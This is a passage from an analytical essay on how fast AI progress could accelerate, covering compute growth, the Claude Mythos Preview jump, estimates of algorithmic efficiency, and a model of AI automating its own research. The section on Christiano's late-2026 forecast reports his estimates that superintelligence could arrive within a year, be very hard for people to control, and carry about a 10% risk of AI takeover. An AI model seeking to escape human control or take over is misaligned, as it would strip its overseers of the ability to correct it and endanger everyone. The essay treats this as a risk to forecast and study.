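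The model can't serve as evidence for continuity, because Davidson assumes continuous improvement. He also assumes that companies deploy AI as soon as they develop it, and he leaves out data. He does show how little follows from continuity. The compute curve also matters in his cases, since the gap varies eightfold between them and the speed only fourfold. Measuring how much effective compute separates the two AIs would remove more of the uncertainty than predicting the growth of compute and algorithms exactly.

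The 2025 estimates of 4.5-fold and threefold growth combine to 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, excluding improvements after pretraining. That is a little below Davidson's median speed. Twice that pace would be 2.3 orders of magnitude a year, faster than his aggressive case. METR's doubling concerns one company and a benchmark index, so it may not translate directly into effective compute, but if it does, crossing his median gap would take about a year and a half.

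### How compute can jump

Davidson's estimates use steady growth rates, but compute can also rise in steps. In his figures, higher spending accounted for most of the past decade's growth, and a company can decide at a single meeting to spend more.

A developer can also redirect chips it already has from serving customers and running experiments to training new models. If its largest training run normally uses a tenth of its chips, it can make the next one several times larger without buying any more. Developers can also draw on compute from elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, and it expects the leading ones to capture a much larger share within a few years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world makes chips. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion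 a year, so speeding up chip production further would take dramatic economic changes.

A compute overhang is hardware that someone could switch to a new task immediately. An overhang can exist within a single training budget. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. The developer can increase that amount fiftyfold without increasing the total. Once reinforcement learning takes up half the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does.

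Something like this may have happened in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability over time. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Developers had begun to use more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer at about the same time, so Epoch can't separate these causes. The three measures also lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest because computers can check the answers.

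Yudkowsky's argument about investment concerns a larger jump. In the September 2021 discussion, he granted that a slightly worse AI would probably exist before an extremely powerful one, but said it might not be the one whose exciting result persuaded a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. In that case, the slightly worse AI would be a small experiment that few people had noticed. The next version might get ten or a hundred times as much compute, and nobody would have spent years selling the versions in between.

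Christiano's answer follows from his premise about investment. If a hundredfold larger run would be very profitable, some competitor would probably have paid for a tenfold larger one already. Scaling laws strengthen this answer, because a developer can use small runs to predict how much a large one will lower the loss. But they don't predict what a lower loss will be worth, so an impressive result can still surprise a company's board. The answer is also weaker for new methods. Nobody has had time to invest in a method invented last month, but companies can already run it on the chips they bought for its predecessor.

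The industry's growth since 2021 has weakened Yudkowsky's example in one respect. It is now ordinary for a board to approve $100 million for AI, and a hundredfold jump in compute from the frontier has become almost impossible. A frontier run in early 2026 may have taken about 10²⁷ operations, so one a hundred times larger would take 10²⁹. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the world's computing power could run about 100 million AI workers with the abilities of GPT-5, and that one H100, a standard AI chip, could run ten of them. That implies the equivalent of 10 million H100s. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run would occupy all of them for more than nine months. A tenfold jump would occupy a fifth of them for about five months, which is difficult to arrange but conceivable. A new method first tried in a small experiment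 could still be scaled up a hundredfold or more.

### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The company tracks its models with AECI, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Its models' scores had risen in a nearly straight line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads the scores off Anthropic's graph as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. At the old rate of 15.7 points a year, that eight-point gain is about six months of progress. Anthropic's own fit has the slope rising 4.28-fold after Opus 4.6, which would make the gain 8.6 months of progress. But the slope rises only 1.86-fold if the break comes one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, so the ratio is a weak basis for a new trend.

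Todd considers four explanations. Mythos Preview might be a fluke, or a case of Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat. AI might have begun to learn general skills that make long tasks much easier, or made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. He finds the fluke and the compute increase most plausible. As evidence for the compute increase, he notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so it may be about five times as large.

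The formula for T gives a rough check. Training compute is about 6ND, so a model with five times the parameters takes five times the compute if the amount of training text stays the same. A fivefold increase in compute, plus two months of ordinary algorithmic progress, equals about eight months of growth in effective compute at the 2025 rates. That is close to what Anthropic measured, so compute could account for the whole jump. The match is not proof, because it assumes the amount of training text stayed the same. If Anthropic had also increased the text fivefold, compute would have risen 25-fold, and the same calculation would give sixteen months.

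Anthropic did have access to much more hardware by then. According to Digital Watch's *Trainium2 power surges as AWS's Project Rainier enters service for Anthropic*, a new Amazon cluster of nearly half a million chips offered the company more than five times the compute behind earlier Claude models. But Anthropic hasn't published how much compute Mythos Preview took. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that it took about 10²⁷ operations, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that this is roughly in line with Epoch's long-run trend for the whole industry.

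A model can be on the industry's trend and still be a large step for the company that built it. A company that trains one new base model a year and keeps to a trend of 4.5-fold a year gets the whole increase in a single release, so its scores would rise in steps even with no change in the yearly average. Todd notes that outside estimates place Mythos Preview on trend in the public ECI, which includes other companies' models. These estimates are not independent evidence, because they convert Anthropic's own scores to the public scale.

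Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to a research advance that humans made without significant help from AI. It withholds the details, which it calls "research-sensitive". A larger training run could also have contributed, since a developer can make a discovery and scale up at the same time. An effective-compute plot couldn't separate the two explanations, because it puts a better algorithm and a bigger run on the same axis.

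Later models are better evidence of whether the change was a one-time jump or a lasting acceleration. If compute caused a one-time jump, later models should follow a line parallel to the old one but higher, whereas a lasting acceleration should make the line steeper. Claude Opus 4.7 fell back on the old line, but it is weak evidence because it came out only nine days after Mythos Preview and Anthropic's Opus models are smaller. A jump alone doesn't fit the newer models in METR's November assessment. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots the scores and finds that they match a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. An unusually large run may therefore explain April's jump, but something else has to explain the faster pace since then.

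Mythos Preview was only four to seven months ahead of trend, so it was not a discontinuity. AI Impacts counts a jump as a moderate discontinuity if it is at least ten years ahead of trend, which means that a faster trend requires a larger jump. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, a developer would need 200 billion times as much of it at once to get ten years ahead. At that rate, almost any jump that developers could actually make would count as continuous.

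### Christiano's forecast in late 2026

Christiano now thinks takeoff could be very fast and very near. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast from November, he gave about a one-in-three chance that developers would build superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. He described it as AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and stressed that he was speaking for himself.

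His reasons concern algorithms much more than hardware. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as worrying mainly that AI is automating its own development, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of research labor. In the formula, that raises g_A without requiring any change in g_C, so limits on chip production don't rule out his forecast unless they also slow the research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that his view changed partly because of METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

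All of this is consistent with his view that progress is continuous. He argued in his 2018 essay that weaker systems would come first and already matter, and by late 2026 weaker systems were proving theorems and speeding up AI research. His economic test is harder to reconcile with the new forecast. World output is still growing slowly, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled within the following year, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first. By his own definition that would be a fast takeoff, even if every model had fit the old compute curve. His predicted order of doublings would hold only if the economy took several years to respond.

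Other forecasters moved in the same direction after METR's assessment, though not all as far. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of that somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He warns that small differences in acceleration can produce very different dates. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. If the 2025 trends sped up by those factors, developers would cross a hundredfold range of effective compute in about sixteen months at the slower pace or about seven at the faster one.

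## Algorithmic progress and the meaning of effective compute

Any estimate of how long takeoff would last needs a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency. Published figures include threefold a year, but they range from less than twofold to sixtyfold. Researchers can estimate training compute by counting chips and hours. Efficiency is harder to estimate because it is a comparison between two methods, and the result depends on the methods chosen, the scale, and the measure of performance.

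### One curve for each date

If developers used the best methods of 2020 to train a series of models from small to large, their losses plotted against compute would lie on one curve. The best methods of 2025 would give another curve, on which any given loss takes less compute to reach. A plot of performance against raw compute therefore has a separate curve for each date, and the leading models of successive years lie on different curves.

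A line through those leading models is steeper than any of the curves, because later models had better methods as well as more compute. Suppose compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency grows threefold a year, and the scaling exponent is 0.05. A tenfold increase in compute then lowers the loss by 11% along a single curve, but by 18% along the line through the leading models, because efficiency rises fivefold in the time compute takes to rise tenfold. Treating that line as a scaling law would therefore overestimate the gain from a sudden tenfold increase in compute with existing methods.

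Effective compute turns the family of curves back into one. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, describes a better method as shifting the curve to the left by some factor. Multiplying a new model's compute by that factor puts the model back on the old curve. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute as its main input because a single number for hardware and algorithms keeps the model manageable. A single factor works only if the curves are parallel when compute is on a logarithmic scale. If they aren't, the factor varies along the curve, and no single value of A describes the new method.

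### Measuring the shift

To measure efficiency directly, a developer trains models of several sizes with the old method and fits a scaling law to their losses, L = L∞ + k × C^(−α). The developer then trains a model with the new method, using compute C_new, and measures its loss, L_new. Solving the old law for compute gives the amount the old method would have needed to match it:

C_old = (k / (L_new − L∞))^(1/α)

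A = C_old / C_new

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer tests every proposed change on a "ladder" of increasingly large models and calculates its efficiency at each size. The team accepts a change only if it reliably saves compute across the ladder without making training less stable or hurting performance on other tests. The team also limits the small models' data to reflect how scarce data is in the final run, since a change that helps when fresh text is plentiful may not help when it is not.

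The calculation magnifies small errors. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, a loss that is 1% lower counts as 22% more compute. If researchers tuned the old method slightly less carefully than the new one, part of the measured gain comes from better tuning.

Outsiders rarely have the old method's curve, so they work from lists of released models with dates, test scores and rough estimates of training compute. Some choose a level of performance and track how the least compute needed to reach it has fallen over time, as in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Others fit a statistical model in which performance depends on compute and date. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with language-model losses. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by putting many benchmarks on a common scale so that they could compare models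 with no tests in common.

Experiments give lower figures. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses the records of a public competition in which entrants train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, of which he is the lead author, compares old and new methods in small training runs and extrapolates to larger ones.

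| Estimate | Approach | Efficiency gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Competition records, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model of language-model losses | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model of combined benchmark scores | 6× | 2× to 50× |
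| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Judgment, including training after pretraining | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach each level | about 60× | |

The 2024 estimate shows how sensitive these figures are to the data used. Its original interval of 5 to 14 months for the required compute to halve corresponds to a gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. With updated data, the central estimate stayed at threefold, but the top of the interval rose to 64-fold. Tracking the model that used the least training compute at each performance level can be even more misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that this pair alone implies a fivefold gain every month, or roughly 240-million-fold a year.

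MIRI's figure is also high because it measures catch-up, which is the fall in compute needed to repeat what another developer has already done. Followers can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Because distillation requires a teacher that has already been trained, it doesn't let the developer of the most capable model reach a new level with the same compute. A catch-up rate is therefore the wrong one to use for the frontier during takeoff.

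The cost of running a model is also easily confused with the cost of training one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance by about a factor of three each year. This matches the threefold estimate for training only by coincidence, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run without making the next one cheaper to train.

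Estimates of A can also include gains already counted in C. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year. An online essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that some of this growth is double-counted. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed, drops to 40% after buying many more, and then has its engineers bring the larger cluster back to 60%. The engineers have made training 1.5 times faster, but an estimate of C that assumes all the chips run at 60% already includes that gain. The essay's author acknowledges having no experience training language models, and Amodei may have meant something else.

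These differences matter less while compute is growing quickly. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, effective compute grows a hundredfold in 2.1 years if efficiency doubles each year, and in about ten months if efficiency rises fiftyfold each year, the two ends of Ho's range. If compute stops growing, the same increase takes 6.6 years and 1.2 years respectively. All the estimates may be out of date for the leading companies. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

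### Methods that improve with scale

Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could explain efficiency gains of tenfold a year, his own best guess. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. He thinks better data explains part of the gap and methods whose value grows with compute explain another part.

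Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls an improvement scale-independent if it saves the same fraction of compute at every size of training run. If it saves half the compute at 10¹⁵ operations, it also saves half at 10²⁵. A scale-dependent algorithm might save half at the smaller size and 99.9% at the larger, so researchers have to measure its savings at many sizes.

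The difference comes from the exponents of the scaling laws. Suppose the old and new methods have the same floor but different exponents, α_old and α_new. Substituting the new method's loss into the old law gives

A(C) = m × C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

where m is a constant. With equal exponents, compute drops out and A is the same everywhere. If the new exponent is 5% larger, A grows by about 12% with every tenfold increase in compute. That sounds negligible, but over ten such increases it more than triples the gain.

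The largest known case is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that processes text one token at a time, to Transformers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At 2017 compute levels, the gap was about 77-fold. In an extrapolation to 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers alone cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else in the estimate contributes a factor of only 2.6.

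Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer with much less, a single factor of about 7 (interval 3 to 46), which amounts to nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. If the real factor grew as models got larger, using a single value would have led them to attribute the later growth to new inventions.

The essay on algorithmic progress describes a hypothetical in which the field switched to Transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing else. By 2025, much larger training runs would have made the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM ten times greater. A researcher still using the LSTM as the reference would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms since 2018, even though the algorithms had not changed.

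Whether there was any progress can thus depend on the choice of reference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever larger Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant twofold advantage over dense Transformers, in which every token passes through the whole network. With compute growing about fourfold a year, a hundredfold larger run would count as nearly 500 times as much effective compute measured against LSTMs and 100 times as much measured against dense Transformers.

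That constant factor of 2 is itself doubtful. Forethought cites two other studies that found larger gains from a mixture of experts, 7-fold at 10²² operations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. These estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grew with compute, which suggests that measured progress also depends on the compute scale when the dense Transformer is the reference.

Recent work shows that new designs can still change the exponent. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), Chen, Vegesna and colleagues trained Transformers that start with fewer layers and add more partway through. Their best version saved a factor of 1.55 in compute at 10²⁰ operations and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹, and they project 2.7 at 10²⁵. Other improvements help less as models grow. In the training competition, Gundlach found slightly larger gains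 on small models than on larger ones, and the competition's founder says that some of the winning tricks are unlikely to scale.

### Which comparison suits fixed compute

Companies may not be able to keep increasing compute during takeoff, so a forecaster needs to know how much new methods would help if compute stopped growing. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to explain the problem. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations. In 2026 it uses new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a better one. According to the scaling law for the 2025 methods, matching the new model with those methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.

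The company could also use the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the gain is 2.5. Both figures are valid, but 2.5 is the right one if compute is fixed, because then the company couldn't follow a discovery with a larger run that made the discovery more valuable. The higher figure measures how much compute the new methods saved on the model the company actually built, and it is the right one if compute keeps growing as before.

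The two figures divide the same total differently. On the 2025 curve, effective compute rose tenfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. If the company scales up compute first and then changes its methods, the extra compute contributes a factor of 3 and the new methods about 3.3. If it changes its methods first, the new methods contribute a factor of 2.5 and the extra compute contributes 4, because the new methods make better use of it. In chess, the split between hardware and software also depended on the order of the upgrades.

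If compute stayed fixed and these gains continued, crossing a hundredfold range would take 5 years at 2.5-fold a year and 3.8 years at 3.3-fold a year. The same correction lowers estimates of the returns parameter r, which is growth in efficiency divided by growth in research inputs.

Davidson expects the correction to be small in practice. He guesses that companies compare their methods with those of a few months earlier, so compute has little time to grow between comparisons. The problem is much larger for historical studies that use the LSTM as a reference, because compute grew enormously after researchers replaced it. Forethought used figures from an earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the actual path of growing compute but only 155-fold at a fixed 10¹⁸ operations. From these gains it calculated doubling times of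 about 7 and 13 months, respectively. Gundlach spreads the 155-fold gain over a longer period, 2012 to 2023, and gets 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling time of 18 months.

Davidson's second figure could still be too high for a world in which compute had been fixed all along, because the company may have needed large experiments to find the 2026 methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a review of past advances by researchers at the University of Chicago, found that the most important ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

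### Better data and better models

"Algorithmic efficiency" is a misleading name if most of the gain comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested whether it does, using a public training recipe (the network's design and training method) and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, including old recipes with new data and new recipes with old data, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run.

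They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed text would favor whichever model had trained on the most similar data. They ran the experiments several times to reduce the noise. At 10¹⁹ operations, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in models was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much.

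The sum of a model effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Better data therefore helped old recipes about as much as new ones, so the two gains can reasonably be multiplied. Their product is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, and data accounts for about two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach got a similar figure, 2.2-fold a year, after adding a rough allowance for data to the competition records.

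The runs used only about a hundred-millionth of the estimated compute of a frontier run in early 2026, and there are good reasons to doubt that the ratio holds at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen training data, while a large one can also learn from poor text. If developers filter the web too strictly, a large model has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

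Small runs also understate the benefit of better model design. Patel and Han think better design mainly helped by making very large runs possible, because it kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A run of 10¹⁹ operations would hardly have had those problems in 2019, so improvements that solve them look almost worthless at that size.

"Better data" can also mean higher-quality text, more text, or text that resembles the benchmark. GPT-2's 2019 training set had about 9 billion tokens, and its developers probably trained on it many times over. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, later matched GPT-2's accuracy on one benchmark with fewer than a third of the training tokens, using each page in a dataset of educational web pages only once. Gundlach suspects that a good part of the saving came from having more text and using it sensibly, and he estimates the gain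 from quality alone at twofold to fourfold. Some of the saving may also have come from the educational pages' resemblance to the benchmark.

Chen and colleagues' experiment is consistent with a large role for improvements other than the newest designs, though it doesn't separate the effects of better data from those of better models. Their 7.4-billion-parameter model used about a twentieth of the compute of a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 from 2020 and matched it on a set of benchmarks. Their new design accounted for a factor of 1.8 in this reduction. The remaining factor of about 11 must come from differences between the standard Transformer they used for comparison, which was trained on modern data, and the one OpenAI trained in 2020.

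If data drives progress, a company with fixed compute could still advance by improving its data. In one recent year, capabilities rose without much growth in training compute, and Ho finds better data a more plausible explanation than scale-dependent algorithms. But curating a fixed stock of human writing can help only so much, and Patel and Han did not test whether AI-written text can extend that stock.

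### How much of the smoothness is built in

Effective compute has a more basic problem, which better data on past models wouldn't solve. Suppose a researcher knows the performance and training compute of every model and has chosen a smooth, steadily rising curve F. For each model, some value of A puts it exactly on the curve:

A(t) = F⁻¹(P(t)) / C(t)

F⁻¹(P) is the effective compute that corresponds to performance P. If a researcher calculates algorithmic efficiency, A, from F⁻¹(P), every possible history of AI fits the curve. If a model trained with ordinary compute performed far above the trend, the formula would give it a large A and move its point to the right until it met the curve. The plot would stay smooth because the jump would be included in A. A gradualist couldn't cite that plot as evidence, since it would look the same if progress had come in many jumps.

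Published estimates are less circular than this. Ho and colleagues assumed that efficiency grew at a steady rate and was the same for every developer at a given date, so individual models could deviate from the fitted curve. But assuming steady growth spreads any real jump over the years around it. The assumption that developers are equally efficient is also false, as Ho now says of his own paper, because some laboratories have better methods than others. If those laboratories also tended to use more compute, the statistics can't separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

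The objection doesn't apply to scaling laws for a single method. Kaplan and colleagues measured how loss fell as they added compute to one kind of Transformer, and the straight line they found didn't depend on any estimate of A. So the smoothness of each curve is an experimental finding. The objection applies to the further claim that progress is smooth across the whole family of curves, which is the claim that matters for AI progress over several years.

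Researchers can answer the objection by measuring A separately. They retrain the old and new methods under the same conditions, fit a curve to each, and use the distance between the curves to predict a result they haven't yet observed. Chen and colleagues did this by tuning each design separately, fitting its scaling law, and then training a model with eight times more compute than any in the fit. Its loss matched the prediction. If the new design's advantage had disappeared at that size, the prediction would have failed, and choosing a new value of A afterwards could not have changed that.

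*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reconstructs a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, compared with 22,000-fold in Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate. The missing factor of 6.5 might come from better data, untested improvements, or errors in either figure. The Transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the gains at 2023 scale are extrapolations, which for the LSTM span roughly five orders of magnitude. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the total considerably.

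Retraining an old method fairly is also difficult. Developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Researchers also cannot estimate the total gain by testing improvements one at a time and multiplying the results. In these experiments, multiplying the individual gains gave 21.7-fold, but the improvements used together produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

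Most such tests measure pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning by design. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) reports that among open reasoning models with the same base-model loss, capability scores still rise, at about half the rate of the best open models' scores.

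Chen and colleagues ran the largest of these retraining experiments, using about a millionth of the compute of an early-2026 frontier run. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that new experiments would now add more than further analysis of old models. Companies that test every change on a series of progressively larger models probably have much of the relevant data already. Davidson has asked them to publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale.

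The available independent measurements only partly support gradualists. Most improvements were small, as Christiano would expect of a crowded field, but the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale. Its benefits arrived gradually largely because developers increased compute gradually. A developer who had suddenly used a hundred times more compute would have gained a little over three years of that measured "algorithmic progress" in one training run.

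## AI-driven research when compute is fixed

Suppose a developer stops adding chips, trains every new model with 10²⁷ operations, and improves only its algorithms and data. On a plot of performance against training compute, its models form a vertical line because they all use the same amount of compute. The line looks the same whether the models came out over ten years or ten weeks.

With compute fixed, g_C is zero and the speed of takeoff depends on g_A alone. Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind g_A. If AI systems do that research, g_A depends on how good AI already is, and improvements in AI can speed up further improvements. A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that accelerates because AI improves algorithms while hardware stays fixed.

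### The feedback loop

A better model can do more research tasks, do them faster, or run on fewer chips, which lets the developer run more copies. Each of these adds research labor. The added labor produces more useful ideas, which raise algorithmic efficiency and so give the developer a still better model from the same chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that this loop can run quickly because a developer can put an improved model to work almost at once. Better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

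AI could add far more research labor than the thousands of human researchers at frontier companies provide. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, with an uncertainty of about tenfold in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than current systems.

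Diminishing returns work against the loop, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Economists describe the balance with a standard equation:

dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

E is research effort, δ is a constant, and λ measures how well research divides among many workers. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

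g_A = δ × E^λ / A^β

Every improvement makes the denominator larger, so a constant workforce produces slower and slower growth. For growth to stay steady, research effort has to grow fast enough to keep the fraction constant, which requires λ × g_E = β × g_A, where g_E is the growth rate of research effort. Rearranging gives the returns parameter:

r = g_A / g_E = λ / β

If r is 2, each doubling of research effort goes with two doublings of algorithmic efficiency.

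Once AI does all the research, r also determines whether progress accelerates. A fixed stock of chips can run a number of AI researchers proportional to A, so E = k × A for some constant k. Substituting this into the growth rate leaves

g_A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and growth speeds up as A rises. If r equals 1, growth stays exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows down.

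### A case with r above 1 and a case below

Chan and colleagues work through a case in which progress accelerates. They average estimates from three subfields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, which roughly matches the sixfold yearly increase that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025. Each later doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before it.

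*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes a table of published estimates that lists r for computer chess as 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. If r is 0.83, β is 1 and the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last.

| Total gain in algorithmic efficiency | Months if r = 1.39 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.83 |
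|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8× | 10.5 | 13.5 | 15 |
| 64× | 15 | 27 | 37 |
| 512× | 17 | 40.5 | 68 |

In the accelerating case, progress after 17 months is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. The equation gives infinite efficiency at about 19 months, so it must stop holding before then. In the chess case, progress after three years is half as fast as at the start, but efficiency has risen 64-fold on the same chips. Both cases leave out the jump in research effort when a company adds millions of AI researchers to its thousands of human ones, which would shorten the early doublings.

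The 17-month figure depends heavily on the inputs. If efficiency had been growing threefold a year, the first doubling would take 7.6 months and the tenfold speed-up about 29 months. The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their rate of progress, whereas in the standard model λ is at most 1. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same r increases the 17 months to about 23.

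Most published central estimates of r are above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compared how fast software improved in several fields with how fast the number of researchers grew, and found that software probably improved faster. Later estimates put r at 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The uncertainty is large, though. For one of the three subfields that Chan and colleagues averaged, the 90% interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

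These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Gains from scale-dependent algorithms may make them too high for a world with fixed compute, but most of them leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make r too low. In one set of estimates, research effort was measured by the number of people who had published papers in a field, which depends on how broadly one defines the field.

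### Why efficiency alone is not enough

In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same doubt applies to millions of copies of a mediocre AI.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. As technology advances, efficiency rises in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). Here A stands for the general level of AI technology. With compute and human staff fixed, an explosion requires both

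r_E = λη / β > 1

and

r_C = λμ / ((1 − ε)β) > 1

The parameter ε lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. When ε is near 0, one neglected task can hold up all the others.

Progress on one condition cannot make up for failure on the other. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less compute to do its share of the work, but the research is still held up until people finish theirs. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same number of AI workers over more tasks.

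Tadepalli estimates r_E by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, so r_E is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For r_C, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software, and estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Tadepalli calculates an r_C of 3.45 from these figures.

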